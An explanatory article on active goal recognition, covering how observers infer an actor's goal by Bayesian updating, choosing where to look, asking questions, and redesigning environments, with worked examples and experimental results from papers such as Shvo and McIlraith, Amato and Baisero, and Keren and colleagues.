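# Active Goal Recognition and Clarifying Questions in Large Goal Spaces

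## What is goal recognition, and what makes it active?

Goal recognition is the problem of inferring an agent's goal from what it does or says. Researchers in artificial intelligence have worked on it since at least the late 1970s, and its uses range from household robots to detecting intruders in computer networks. They call the agent with the goal the actor and the agent trying to infer it the observer. Either may be a person or a machine. In most of this work the observer only watches, but in active goal recognition it also chooses actions that affect what it learns.

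Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), compare goal recognition to planning in reverse, because a recognizer starts from some of the actions and looks for the goal instead of starting from a goal and looking for actions that reach it. In the current form of the problem, as in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), the recognizer receives a finite set of candidate goals, a model of the actor's world and its starting state, and a sequence of observed actions. It then ranks the goals or gives each one a probability.

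An older approach to goal recognition keeps only the goals for which some optimal plan fits the observations. This is too strict for actors who stray from optimal plans. In an example from Ramírez and Geffner, a walker on a grid has six possible destinations and takes a slightly roundabout path that fits no shortest route to any of them. The older approach would rule out all six, including the one the walker eventually reaches.

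### Belief, Bayes' rule and entropy

Suppose a person is about to leave a building with three exits: a street door, a garage and a garden gate. The observer doesn't know which exit the person will use, so it gives each a probability of 1/3. Each candidate goal is a hypothesis, and the probabilities together are the observer's belief. A long corridor runs from the lobby towards the street door and the garage, and forks only at its far end. A shorter corridor runs from the lobby to the garden. People heading for the street or the garage take the long corridor nine times in ten, and people heading for the garden take it two times in ten. The observer now sees the person in the long corridor.

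Bayes' rule multiplies the earlier probability of each goal by the likelihood of the observation under that goal, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1:

P(goal | observation) = P(observation | goal) × P(goal) ÷ (the sum of this product over all goals)

| Exit | Belief before | Likelihood of the long corridor | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street door | 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.300 | 0.45 |
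| Garage | 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.300 | 0.45 |
| Garden gate | 1/3 | 0.2 | 0.067 | 0.10 |

Entropy measures the uncertainty in a belief. It is the sum of p × log2(1/p) over all the hypotheses, in bits, and equals log2 N for N equally likely goals. The observer's belief had an entropy of log2 3, or 1.585 bits, before the sighting and 1.369 bits after it. The sighting removed only 0.216 bits because it fits two of the three exits equally well.

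The likelihoods in this example are invented, and a real recognizer needs some way to get them. Ramírez and Geffner derive them from costs. For each goal, a planning program finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions and the cheapest plan that does not. If Δ is the first cost minus the second, then

P(observed | goal) ÷ P(not observed | goal) = exp(−βΔ)

where β sets how strongly the actor favors cheap plans. They illustrate the idea with an agent that can move only horizontally or vertically and whose first step is upward. Three goals lie above it, one to the left, one straight ahead and one to the right. The upward step is on a shortest path to each of them. Avoiding it costs nothing extra on the way to the left or right goal, but it costs two extra moves on the way to the middle one. With β = 1 the step has a likelihood of 0.88 under the middle goal and 0.5 under the others,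 so equal starting probabilities become about 0.47 for the middle and 0.27 for each side.

The method is an approximation because it compares only the best plan of each kind and ignores how many plans there are. If a goal has four equally good plans and only one fits the observations, the formula gives even odds when the correct probability is one in four.

### Where watching stops helping

Once the person walks down the corridor past the last side passage to the garden, the observer can rule out the garden gate. The street door and the garage now each have probability one half, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Every further sighting in the corridor is equally likely under both goals, so the probabilities don't change until the person reaches the fork. An observer that has to open the right door in time may need to know the goal sooner.

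*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) proves that an action equally likely under two goals leaves the belief between them unchanged. It also proves that an action optimal for both goals cannot bring that belief to certainty, however rational the actor is. In the paper's example, a person and a robot build one of two shapes out of blocks. At one stage, the first shape requires the next block at the side, while for the second shape the side and the top serve equally well. An efficient builder of the first shape always chooses the side, and an efficient builder of the second chooses it half the time. If the robot gave the first shape a probability of b, seeing a block placed at the side raises that probability only to 2b/(1 + b). When the person wants the first shape and the robot starts at 0.25, the probability rises to 0.4, so the robot still favors the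 second shape and completes it with its next block.

Waiting helps when two plans start with the same steps and differ later. *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (Goldman, Geib and Miller, 2013; first published in 1999) describes a space station where an operator opens a panel and starts a generator. Both steps could serve either to increase the power supply or to raise the oxygen level. If the operator goes on to other things and the oxygen generator stays off, more power becomes the better explanation. A missing action is also evidence, provided the observer would have seen it.

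### What an active observer can do

An observer with a bit of doubt left, and no time to wait, can look elsewhere, change the situation or ask.

Looking elsewhere means choosing where the next observation comes from. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas et al., 2025) describes an observer that can place one monitor on a map with two possible destinations. A monitor on the best route to both will almost certainly detect the actor but reveal almost nothing about which destination the actor is heading for. A monitor on the route to only one of them is informative whether or not it detects the actor. In the building example, once the garden is ruled out, and if people take the direct route, a camera in the shared corridor provides 0 bits of information and a camera just past the fork provides the one remaining bit.

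*Active Goal Recognition* (Shvo and McIlraith, 2020) gives the example of a terrorist leaving a city by plane, train or bus. The police have fixed cameras and a drone, but can block only one route. The zoo is on the best route to the airport and not on a best route to either station, so if the drone finds the man there, the airport is the only hypothesis left. Shvo and McIlraith also simulated a failure of the ordinary sensors while several hypotheses were still open. The passive observer never narrowed them down, but the observer that could plan its own checks eventually identified the true goal.

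The observer can also change the situation. An obstacle on a shared route may force the actor to show which way it means to go, and Shvo and McIlraith mention earlier work by Kabanza and colleagues (2010) on provoking an actor into revealing moves. Intervening is a stronger act than looking because it can alter what the observer wants to know. For example, if police flew the terrorist to the airport in a helicopter, they would know where he ended up but would have learned nothing about where he had been going.

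The most direct way to learn an actor's goal is to ask. Mirsky and colleagues (2018) had the observer ask the actor about its plan and use each answer to eliminate hypotheses. This requires an actor who is willing to answer truthfully, which rules it out for the police but makes it the natural choice for an assistant.

These methods differ in how well they fit the keyhole assumption, which is that the actor neither knows about the observer nor reacts to it. Masters and Vered survey the assumptions behind goal recognition in *What's the Context?* (2021) and find that this one is the default. The alternatives are intended recognition, in which a cooperative actor tries to make its goal clear, and deceptive recognition, in which the actor tries to hide it. The keyhole assumption still holds if the observer uses a hidden camera. It holds less well if the observer places an obstacle, since the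 actor must at least respond to the obstacle, and it no longer holds if the observer asks a question. Other common defaults are that the actor has one goal, does not change it and pursues it reasonably efficiently, but people who ask an assistant for help do not always behave this way.

### Planning with a hidden goal

An active observer has to decide what to do before it knows the goal, and what it does now affects what it will know later. The usual model for such decisions is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each step the agent acts, the state of the world changes, perhaps partly by chance, and the agent receives a reward and an observation that reveals only part of the state. The agent can keep a belief over the possible states and update it by Bayes' rule. This belief contains everything from the history that matters for choosing the next action, so a solution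 is a rule that assigns an action to every belief.

*Active Goal Recognition* (Amato and Baisero, 2019) uses a household robot to show how a person's goal can be part of the hidden state. The robot must clean the bathroom, fetch food from the kitchen and open whichever of two doors the person it assists is heading for. Both the person's position and their intended door are hidden. The robot can see the person only from certain places, and each step it takes carries a penalty. A good solution weighs going to look at the person against continuing to clean, without needing a separate rule for gathering information.

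The person in this example is part of the environment. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead treats the person as a second decision-maker. In its model, which researchers now call an assistance game, a human and a robot share one reward, but only the human knows what it is. The human is the principal, the person the robot acts for.

One of their examples shows why the second decision-maker matters. The human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.51, a human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. A robot that began with no idea of θ would conclude that it is above one half and make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 0.02 less than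 two paperclips, the robot can infer that the human has almost no preference between them and make 50 of each, worth 50. The shared reward gives the principal a reason to teach and the assistant a reason to learn, by asking if necessary, although neither aim appears in the reward.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the search for the best pair of strategies can be reduced to a POMDP. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) takes a more modest approach. It fixes a model of how the human behaves, so that the assistant alone faces a POMDP. Either way the problem is hard to solve exactly, and the second approach is only as good as its model of the human.

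A principal's requests are also actions, and people with different goals would make different requests. Perrault and Allen, in *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts* (1980), give the example of a store clerk who hears "Where are the steaks?" and replies by asking how many the customer wants. The clerk has inferred a goal that the customer did not state. Perrault and Allen built a program on this principle that played an information clerk at a railway station.

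*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying et al., 2024) formalizes the same idea with Bayes' rule. For each possible goal and plan, the assistant multiplies the likelihood of the person's movements by the likelihood of their words, and it gets the second likelihood from a large language model. "Can you pass me the red key?" is ambiguous in a room with several red keys, but only one of them may be useful on the route the person is taking. Similarly, someone who has set out three plates and asks for forks and knives probably wants three of each.

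An assistant that acts as well as watches can make a mistake if it counts its own behavior as evidence of the person's goal. For example, if it has stood still so far, it may infer that the person's goal requires no help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore update the assistant's belief about the goal using only the person's actions and words.

### Too many goals, and a price for finding out

Everything described so far assumes a list of possible goals. The method of Ramírez and Geffner runs a planner twice for each goal, which is manageable for the 20 words in their largest test but unworkable when a principal might want any of countless things. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Theirs, in which an assistant helps to build a house in the block-building game Minecraft, has more than 10^400. If all of these were equally likely, the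 entropy would be about 1,329 bits, and a yes-or-no answer removes at most one bit on average. In practice, some houses are much more likely than others, since walls tend to stand on foundations and roofs on walls, and an assistant can use that. But the observer can no longer check the goals one by one, and for a request such as "help me plan my mother's birthday", even the contents of a complete list are unclear.

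Gathering information about a goal also takes time and effort. Amato and Baisero note that the observer may have to move a camera or robot and has less time for other tasks. An obstacle in the corridor forces the actor to take a detour, and a question takes the principal's time and attention. An assistant should therefore ask only if the answer is likely to improve its final choice enough to justify the interruption. For example, if it would dig the same foundation for every house the principal might still want, it has no reason yet to ask about the roof.

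## How can an observer look in the right place to learn a goal sooner?

In a building where one corridor forks toward two remaining exits, the right place for a camera is just past the fork. In a city, a warehouse or a computer network, there may be a dozen possible goals and hundreds of places to check, so the observer needs a method for choosing where to look. It also has to choose when to look, because looking too early can reveal nothing and each look may take time from other work.

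### Checking for what only one goal requires

Shvo and McIlraith build the observer's plan out of tests. A test consists of a sensing action and the conditions that must hold before the observer can perform it. For example, to learn whether a fleeing terrorist is at the zoo entrance, the police must get a camera there and then look.

The result of a test refutes a goal if no plan for that goal, even a roundabout one, fits both the result and the earlier observations. For example, if the police discover that roadblocks cut off every road to the airport, they can rule out an escape by plane. A result confirms a goal if at least one optimal plan for it fits. This confirmation is weak, since a single result can confirm several goals. The observer drops every goal that a result refutes or fails to confirm. Dropping unconfirmed goals shortens the list much faster than dropping only refuted ones,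 but it can eliminate the true goal if the actor takes a detour.

Shvo and McIlraith use landmarks, an idea from automated planning, to decide which test to run. A landmark for a goal is a fact that is true at some point in every plan that achieves the goal. For example, anyone who wants to put block A on block B must at some moment be holding A while the top of B is clear. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) scores each landmark by its uniqueness, 1 divided by the number of candidate goals that share it. In the paper's example, an actor stacks lettered blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD from top to bottom. All three words need D on the table, so that fact scores 1/3. E on top of D scores 1/2 because only RED and BED need it. B on top of E scores 1 because only BED needs it, so an observer who sees it knows the word is BED.

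The observer in the city example looks for the landmark with the highest score. Being at the library is a landmark for the airport but not for either station. Shvo and McIlraith turn this into an ordinary planning problem, where the task is to reach a state in which the man is at the library and the observer has checked. A planning program works out the steps, such as flying the drone to the library and switching on its camera. A goal recognizer then updates the list of goals. If the drone finds the man, only the airport remains, and the police can set up their one roadblock at the zoo, further along the same route. The scenario comes from *Counterplanning using Goal Recognition and Landmarks* (Pozanco, E-Martín and colleagues, 2018), which is about how to stop an opponent from reaching a goal.

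The observer uses landmarks only to choose where to look. If the library lies on one of several equally short routes to the train station, it is not a landmark for the station, but a man heading there could still pass it. So the observer relies on the recognizer, not the list of landmarks, to decide which goals to drop.

A goal that lies on the way to another goal is harder to identify. Suppose every road to the airport passes the bus station. Whatever the man must do to reach the bus station, he must also do to reach the airport, so the bus station has no landmark of its own. Pereira and colleagues exclude such nested goals from their proofs. The best evidence that the man is going to the bus station would be that he never appears further along the road, but this method makes little use of such evidence. An observer who sees an empty road can't eliminate any goal, because the man may not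 have got there yet.

High uniqueness is also a poor guide when the list is long. Suppose there are 15 equally likely goals, the actor has had time to do whatever its goal requires, and each fact occurs only under the goals that require it. Checking for a fact that only one goal requires gives 0.35 bits on average, because the answer is nearly always no. Checking for a fact that seven goals require gives almost a full bit. Shvo and McIlraith point out that an observer with probabilities for its goals could choose tests by information gain instead.

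### How much sooner the active observer knew

Shvo and McIlraith measured the benefit by convergence, a metric from *Towards Online Goal Recognition Combining Goal Mirroring and Landmarks* (Vered, Pereira and colleagues, 2018). Convergence is the share of all observations remaining when the recognizer settles on the true goal, or zero if it never does. If the actor's plan produces 20 observations and the recognizer settles on the true goal after the twelfth, convergence is 40%.

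The experiments covered seven domains with 15 problems in each. In one, an attacker breaks into servers and the observer can inspect the server logs. In another, the actor crosses a grid with locked doors and the observer can check which keys are missing. The passive and active observers both received the ordinary observations one by one, but the active observer could also run a test after each.

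| Domain | Candidate goals (average) | Observations (average) | Convergence, active | Convergence, passive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer intrusion | 15 | 11.5 | 79.4% | 66.3% |
| Grid with keys | 7.5 | 19.2 | 51.7% | 40.2% |
| Package delivery | 10 | 18.7 | 61.4% | 48.3% |
| City escape | 6 | 7.3 | 90.3% | 84.8% |
| Depots | 8.5 | 24.1 | 52.4% | 37.8% |
| Dock-worker robots | 6.5 | 38.6 | 65.9% | 44.1% |
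| Air travel | 7.5 | 13.3 | 73.2% | 62.7% |

The active observer converged earlier in every domain. In the grid, the difference of 11.5 percentage points amounts to about two of the actor's steps. The difference is about eight steps for the dock-worker robots and less than half a step in the city. The active observer also ruled out wrong goals faster. After a fifth of the observations in the grid, it still had 10% of the wrong goals on its list, or less than one on average, while the passive observer had 80%, or about five. The gap in convergence is smaller, probably because an observer converges only after ruling out the last wrong goal.

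The active observer had everything the passive one had plus the test results, so some improvement was almost certain. The size of that improvement is harder to interpret because the tests took no time. A drone needs time to reach the library, and a lead of two steps in the grid disappears if the observer must walk three steps to check for a key. Shvo and McIlraith acknowledge that an active observer will not necessarily recognize the goal sooner once its own planning and travel time are counted. The simulation also simplified the tests by ignoring whether the actor had actually reached the landmark. If the true goal required the landmark, a random draw decided whether the observer found it, and otherwise the result was always no.

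All the actors followed optimal plans, and the sensors made no errors. These conditions made the recognizer less likely to rule out the true goal. It was developed by Vered and colleagues and saves time by discarding goals whose final landmark the actor seems to have passed. In Vered and colleagues' own experiments, which included suboptimal plans, this pruning often removed the true goal. In the intrusion domain, the true goal was still on the list at 75.5% of the steps, compared with 100% without pruning.

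The planner needed less than three seconds for each observer plan, since each contained only one test. In general, deciding whether a suitable plan exists can take doubly exponential time in the worst case. Shvo and McIlraith removed any observer action that could create or destroy a landmark, so that the observer would not interfere with the actor's plans.

### When looking competes with other work

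Amato and Baisero, whose household robot also has a bathroom to clean, make the observer's own job part of the problem. The observer can work, look, or commit itself to a view of the actor's goal, for example by opening a door. Its reward in state s for action a depends on which kind of action it is:

- R(s, a) = −c_work(s, a) if a is part of the observer's own job
- R(s, a) = −c_look(s, a) if a is a look at the actor
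- R(s, a) = −c_decide(s, a) if a commits the observer to a goal

The state includes the actor's hidden goal, so the same decision can bring a large gain or a large loss depending on that goal. The observer maximizes total gains minus total losses, so looking is worthwhile only if it leads to better decisions later.

In the first of the two test domains, an actor walks along a corridor with 21 doors. Only the actor knows which door it is heading for, and it waits there until the observer opens that door remotely. The observer earns 10 points for each step of work and loses 2 for each look. It can't work while it looks, so each look leaves it 12 points worse off than working would. Opening the right door while the actor is standing at it earns 100 points, and any other attempt loses 100. A blind guess among the 21 doors would lose about 90 points on average, even if the actor had already arrived.

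In the best strategy, the observer works for several steps and then looks once. If the actor has stopped, the observer opens the door; otherwise, it goes back to work and checks again a few steps later. A single look can be enough to show that the actor has stopped. For instance, if the actor started in the middle and moves one position per step, finding it four positions away after six steps means that it is waiting. A look after two steps would show only which way the actor had gone, which the observer could not yet use.

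The second domain is a room with four task stations and a work station hidden behind a wall. The actor visits all four task stations and needs help at the last one, which is its secret goal. The observer earns 5 points per step at the work station, loses 1 point for each move, and gains or loses 100 by offering help. It sees the actor only when nothing blocks the line between them, so it cannot simply choose to look. The best strategy is to go straight to the work station, leave when the actor should be nearing its last station, find the actor, help it, and return to work.

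Amato and Baisero simulated 1,000 episodes in each domain and compared this observer with three others. One could always see the actor without penalty, one only did its own work, and one only watched the actor.

| Average return | Corridor | Room |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the actor for free | 223.1 | 104.6 |
| Balances work and looking | 205.3 | 102.8 |
| Only works | 157.1 | 72.5 |
| Only attends to the actor | 68.1 | 53.3 |

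The balancing observer scored about 18 points lower than the observer with free information in the corridor, but less than 2 points lower in the room. In the room, it gave help at steps 13 to 16, depending on the station, compared with steps 12 to 14 for the observer with free information. The balancing observer stayed uncertain for longer, but its uncertainty fell in time for the decision.

Getting a good convergence score is therefore a different aim from getting a good return. The convergence score improves when the observer learns the goal early, even if it has no use for that knowledge yet. The corridor observer would score badly during the steps when it works instead of looking, although working is the right choice. Early knowledge matters more when preparation takes time, as when police still have to set up a roadblock.

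These results depend on payoffs that Amato and Baisero chose by hand, and on a solver that works out a complete strategy in advance. The corridor has only 462 states, one for each combination of the actor's 22 possible situations and 21 possible goals. The room has 6,084 states, and the solver failed on versions with more than about 6,000. An open 20-by-20 grid with three possible goals has 480,000 combinations of observer position, actor position and goal. Amato and Baisero suggested methods that plan only the next action, then plan again after seeing the result.

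### Why seeing nothing is evidence

Zhang and colleagues take up that suggestion for an observer whose only job is to learn the goal. Their observer keeps a joint belief, which assigns a probability to every combination of the actor's position and goal. The update at each step is

j_t(s, g) ∝ P(o_t | s, u_t) × Σ_s′ P(s | s′, g) × j_(t−1)(s′, g)

where s is the actor's position now and s′ its position one step earlier, g is a goal, u_t is the observer's own position and o_t is what it sees. The sum moves the belief forward, by asking where an actor with each goal would have gone next. The first factor then reduces the probability of positions that don't fit what the observer sees. The sign ∝ means that the observer rescales the results to add up to 1. Adding up the probabilities for one goal over all positions gives the belief in that goal.

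The position matters because it determines what the observer should expect to see. Suppose a person in a building is equally likely to be heading for the street door or the garage. By now, they would have reached the street passage with probability 0.8 if heading for the street door, or the ramp with probability 0.9 if heading for the garage. Otherwise, they would still be in the corridor. A camera in the street passage shows nobody.

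| Position | Goal | Belief before | Belief after seeing nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street passage | Street door | 0.40 | 0 |
| Corridor | Street door | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Garage ramp | Garage | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Corridor | Garage | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The belief that the garage is the goal has risen from 0.5 to 0.83 without a sighting. The same empty picture taken just after the person left the lobby would not have changed the belief, because the person could not have reached the passage by then.

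Many passive recognizers ignore such evidence and treat a moment without a sighting as missing data. Zhang and colleagues compared a recognizer of this kind with the joint belief on identical sequences of observations. The joint belief converged earlier in every setting they tried, with each of four methods for steering the observer. Since the observations were the same, the gain came from better inference. That gain depends on a reasonable model of how the actor moves. If the person had stopped in the corridor to take a phone call, the observer would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the empty passage.

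### Choosing the next look

To choose where to look next, the observer needs a score for beliefs. The obvious one is the probability it assigns to the true goal, but it doesn't know which goal is true. Zhang and colleagues use the expected value of that probability instead. The observer believes that goal g is true with probability b(g), and in that case its score would be b(g), so the expected score is

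R = Σ b(g)²

This score is 0.5 when two goals are equally likely and 1 when the goal is certain. In the building, a camera in the street passage has a 0.4 probability of showing the person, which gives a score of 1, and a 0.6 probability of showing nobody, which gives a score of 0.72. The expected score is therefore 0.83. It is 0.51 for a camera in the shared corridor and 0.91 for one on the garage ramp. The ramp is the best choice because people heading for the garage are the most likely to have reached a place where the camera would see them.

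Looking one step ahead is not always enough, since the observer may have to travel several steps before it sees anything. Zhang and colleagues add up the scores of future steps, with less weight on later ones, and estimate the total by Monte Carlo tree search. Starting from the current belief, each simulation tries an action for the observer, draws a goal and a move for the actor, predicts what the observer would see, and updates the belief. The search averages the results and runs more simulations of actions that have done well so far. The observer takes the action with the best average and then repeats the search, using 100 simulations for each step.

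The tests used grids of 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 cells and three starting distances between the observer and the actor. Each of the six settings had 50 tasks, and each task had three candidate goals. The observer could see a 5-by-5 area in front of it unless obstacles blocked the view. The actor had private preferences among the cells, so its route could look inefficient.

The main baseline for tree search was a greedy rule that used the joint belief but did not plan ahead and always moved toward the actor's most likely position. Two other observers used only sightings. One moved at random, and the other searched for the actor and then followed it. Convergence here means the share of the episode remaining when the observer's belief in the true goal reaches 0.5 and stays there.

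| Grid | Starting distance | Random moves | Search and follow | Greedy rule | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 3 cells | 12% | 26% | 35% | 39% |
| 10 × 10 | 5 cells | 3% | 14% | 27% | 22% |
| 10 × 10 | 7 cells | 3% | 9% | 24% | 21% |
| 20 × 20 | 3 cells | 21% | 31% | 45% | 51% |
| 20 × 20 | 5 cells | 9% | 12% | 31% | 30% |
| 20 × 20 | 10 cells | 6% | 8% | 22% | 12% |

Tree search did best when the actor started nearby, and the greedy rule did best in the other four settings. With 50 tasks per setting, a difference of one or three points could easily be chance. But the greedy rule was clearly better on the large grid with a distant actor, where it identified the true goal by the end of 60% of the tasks, compared with 30% for tree search.

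Zhang and colleagues think the search was too shallow. In these grids, the observer gets a strong signal only when it sees the actor, and on the large grid the search looked just four steps ahead on average. An observer that starts ten cells away and can see five cells ahead will often need more than four steps to see the actor. Most of the simulated futures then contain no sighting, so they provide little basis for choosing a direction. The greedy rule avoids this problem because it heads for the actor regardless of distance. On the small grid, the search looked eight steps ahead and its results stayed much closer to the greedy rule's.

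Rare sightings may not fully explain why tree search did worse than the greedy rule. Zhang and colleagues also gave tree search the greedy rule's measure, the distance to the actor's most likely position, and it still did worse. That measure changes with almost every step, so the search no longer had to wait for a sighting. Its estimates may have been too rough because it ran only 100 simulations per move.

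The greedy rule works in this world because an observer close to the actor usually learns something. But in the building, an observer using the rule would follow the person down the shared corridor and learn nothing. In the network intrusion domain, there may be no single position to approach. Tree search doesn't need a new rule for each domain, but it does need a model of the actor and enough computing time to look far ahead.

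### Actors who don't all behave alike

The accuracy of the joint belief depends on its assumptions about how the actor moves. One person who wants coffee walks straight to the machine, while another stops to check email first. If the observer expects everyone to take the shortest route, it will treat the detour as evidence that coffee is not the goal.

*Neurosymbolic Active Goal Recognition in Partially Observable Environments* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a hidden behavior type to the joint belief. The type stays fixed during an episode and affects how the actor pursues its goal. For example, actors of one type dislike walking near walls. The observer infers position, goal and type together, so it can attribute a detour to the actor's type rather than to a different goal. The experiments use four types, so the belief has four times as many entries.

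They also replaced the handwritten model of the actor with a vision-language model, a neural network that takes both images and text. They trained it on recorded routes labeled with the actor's goal and type. Given a picture of the grid and a description of the goal and type, it predicts the actor's next moves. The observer uses these predictions as likelihoods in Bayes' rule. The observer runs the model only when it can see the actor, because otherwise it would have to run the model for every position the actor might be in.

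The tests used 1,535 tasks on grids of 10 by 10, 12 by 12 and 15 by 15 cells. The table shows convergence for each starting distance, averaged over the three grid sizes.

| Starting distance | Handwritten models | Learned actor model, all predictions | Learned actor model, confident predictions only | Learned observer strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cells | 37.3% | 30.7% | 38.7% | 36.3% |
| 5 cells | 29.7% | 27.7% | 30.0% | 32.3% |
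| 7 cells | 22.7% | 20.7% | 22.3% | 23.3% |

When the observer used all of the learned model's predictions, it converged later than with the handwritten model in all nine combinations of grid size and distance. The largest loss was on the smallest grid with the actor nearby, where convergence fell from 38% to 28%. The observer uses the learned model often there because the actor is often in view.

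Zhang, Huang and colleagues attribute the losses to the model's low-confidence predictions. Under Bayes' rule, any difference between likelihoods counts as evidence, even if it comes from an error in the model. Suppose the model gives the actor's move a probability of 0.3 under a wrong goal and 0.2 under the right one, when the two should be equal. One such error multiplies the odds in favor of the wrong goal by 1.5, and five in a row multiply them by more than 7.

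Discarding low-confidence predictions and using a simple distance-based rule instead removed most of the damage but brought little improvement over the handwritten model. Convergence was higher in three of the nine combinations, the same in three and lower in three. It is hard for a learned model to do better in a grid world, because a good handwritten model already exists. A learned model could help more in a kitchen or an office, where nobody knows how to model people's movements by hand.

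In a separate experiment, the observer learned its own strategy. It received a picture of its current belief, and training rewarded it for keeping the actor in view, reducing its uncertainty and naming the right goal. The learned strategy did better than the handwritten one in six of the nine combinations, mostly on the larger grids, and worse in two. On the smallest grid with a distant actor, its convergence was 20%, compared with 24% for the handwritten strategy. Training can therefore replace a strategy written for one domain, although the reward for keeping the actor in view still builds in the idea behind the greedy rule.

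### Short lists of goals

The candidate goals in these experiments come from short lists. Shvo and McIlraith's domains average between 6 and 15 goals, Amato and Baisero's corridor has 21 doors, and the grid tasks of 2025 have three destinations. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, point out that people who work with robots often have goals that don't come from a fixed set.

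Both main methods need more computation as the list of candidate goals grows. The landmark method must find the landmarks of every candidate goal, and the joint belief needs an entry for every combination of position and goal. Neither calculation is possible as it stands for the Minecraft assistant. The assistant also has no fork in a corridor where a camera could reveal which house the person has in mind.

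## Can the observer change the situation so that the goal shows?

An observer that controls a building can make people's routes separate sooner, for example by closing part of a shared corridor. Placing a camera just past the fork, by contrast, reveals nothing until the actor gets there. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) introduced the problem of finding a small change to an environment that would make any actor reveal its goal as early as possible.

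### Making routes separate earlier

One example is an airport hall with one entrance and two gates, one for domestic and one for international flights. Passengers take a shortest route, moving forward or sideways one cell at a time. One gate is ahead to the left and the other ahead to the right, so a passenger can walk straight for four steps before having to turn.

A sequence of steps is non-distinctive if optimal plans for two different goals can both begin with it. The worst-case distinctiveness of an environment is the length of its longest non-distinctive sequence. In the hall it is 4. A barrier directly in front of the entrance lowers it to 0, because every passenger must turn left or right immediately.

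The barrier doesn't make anyone walk further, since turning first and then going straight takes as many steps as the reverse. Keren and colleagues require every change to leave the length of the shortest plan for each goal the same. Among the changes that meet this condition, they look for the lowest worst-case distinctiveness, and break ties by choosing the change that forbids the fewest actions.

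They tested the method on planning problems with randomly chosen sets of goals. Given 30 minutes per problem, it found an improvement in 47% of problems on a grid with keys, 21% in plain grid navigation, 14% in package delivery and 9% in stacking blocks into words. Where it helped, it typically saved about three steps, or one step in the block problems. Many shared steps are unavoidable. For example, anyone spelling RED or BED from top to bottom must put E on D, so forbidding that move would make both words impossible.

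The single barrier in the hall also depends on passengers never wasting a step. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019) show that if passengers may take up to two extra steps, worst-case distinctiveness is 6 with or without the barrier. Three barriers are then needed to reduce it to 0.

People don't always take the shortest path to a goal. In *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024) had 200 people navigate small grids online. Assuming that people take a shortest path predicted 71% of their moves in the test data, while a neural network trained on other participants' moves predicted 84%. The researchers then used the network to redesign 30 grids, with up to 20 changes each, and had another 200 people navigate either the original or a redesigned version. In the redesigned grids, people with different goals shared fewer moves, and a Bayesian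 recognizer identified their goals more accurately. However, the researchers limited only the number of changes, not the extra distance people had to travel.

A robot that shares a table with a person can arrange the table to make the person's goal easier to predict. *Workspace Optimization Techniques to Improve Prediction of Human Motion During Human-Robot Collaboration* (Tung, Roncone and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that chooses where to place objects and project virtual obstacles, so that a person reaching for one object moves differently from a person reaching for another. The person could still pick any object and change their mind midway. The layouts with virtual obstacles led to more accurate predictions from less training data, both in an online cooking game and at a real table with a robot arm.

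### Why the worst case can mislead

*Active Goal Recognition Design* (Gall, Ruml and Keren, 2021) gives an example in which worst-case distinctiveness does not reflect a useful change. There are three equally likely goals, A, B and C. One passage leads to A and continues to B, while another leads to a fork between B and C. If each passage is six steps long, worst-case distinctiveness is 6.

Now the observer closes the stretch between A and B. People heading for B can still use the other passage without taking extra steps, so anyone who enters the passage to A must want A, and reveals this with the first step. The average number of steps that leave the goal unclear falls from 6 to 4, but worst-case distinctiveness is still 6 because B and C still share the other passage. An observer that considered only the worst case would see no reason to close the stretch.

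The average has a weakness too, because it ignores how much time remains once the goal is known. In another example, an observer can remove one of two shared routes. On the first, an actor whose goal is three steps away doesn't reveal it until the last step. On the second, an actor whose goal is four steps away doesn't reveal it until the third. Removing either route improves the average by the same amount, but the nearer goal is more urgent. Gall and colleagues therefore prefer to minimize the expected share of the plan that the actor has completed when its goal becomes clear. Removing the first route lowers this share from 2/3 to 1/3 for the nearer goal, while removing the second lowers it from 1/2 to 1/4 for the farther one. The first reduction is larger, so the observer should remove the first route.

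That order matters mainly to an observer that must act while the actor is already moving. An architect can make both changes before anyone arrives. Gall and colleagues describe a toddler running toward both a sand pit and a dangerously tall slide. If a wall stood between the two, her path would show early which one she wanted, but the playground has no wall. Her caregiver can instead step into the middle of the path, so that she has to go left or right.

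### Taking turns with the actor

In the online version, the observer and the actor take turns, and each sees what the other has just done. The observer may block routes, but it must leave open at least one of the original optimal plans for every goal that is still possible. The actor always follows an optimal plan and doesn't anticipate the observer's moves. If a block spoils its plan, it switches to another optimal one.

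The observer chooses its move by searching a tree of possible futures:

V(s) = min_a Σ_m P(m | s, a) × V(s after a and m)

Here, s is the current situation, a is the observer's move, and m is the actor's reply. The observer takes the minimum over its own moves because it can choose them, and the average over the actor's moves because it can only predict them. A branch ends when one goal is left, and its value is the share of the plan the actor has completed by then.

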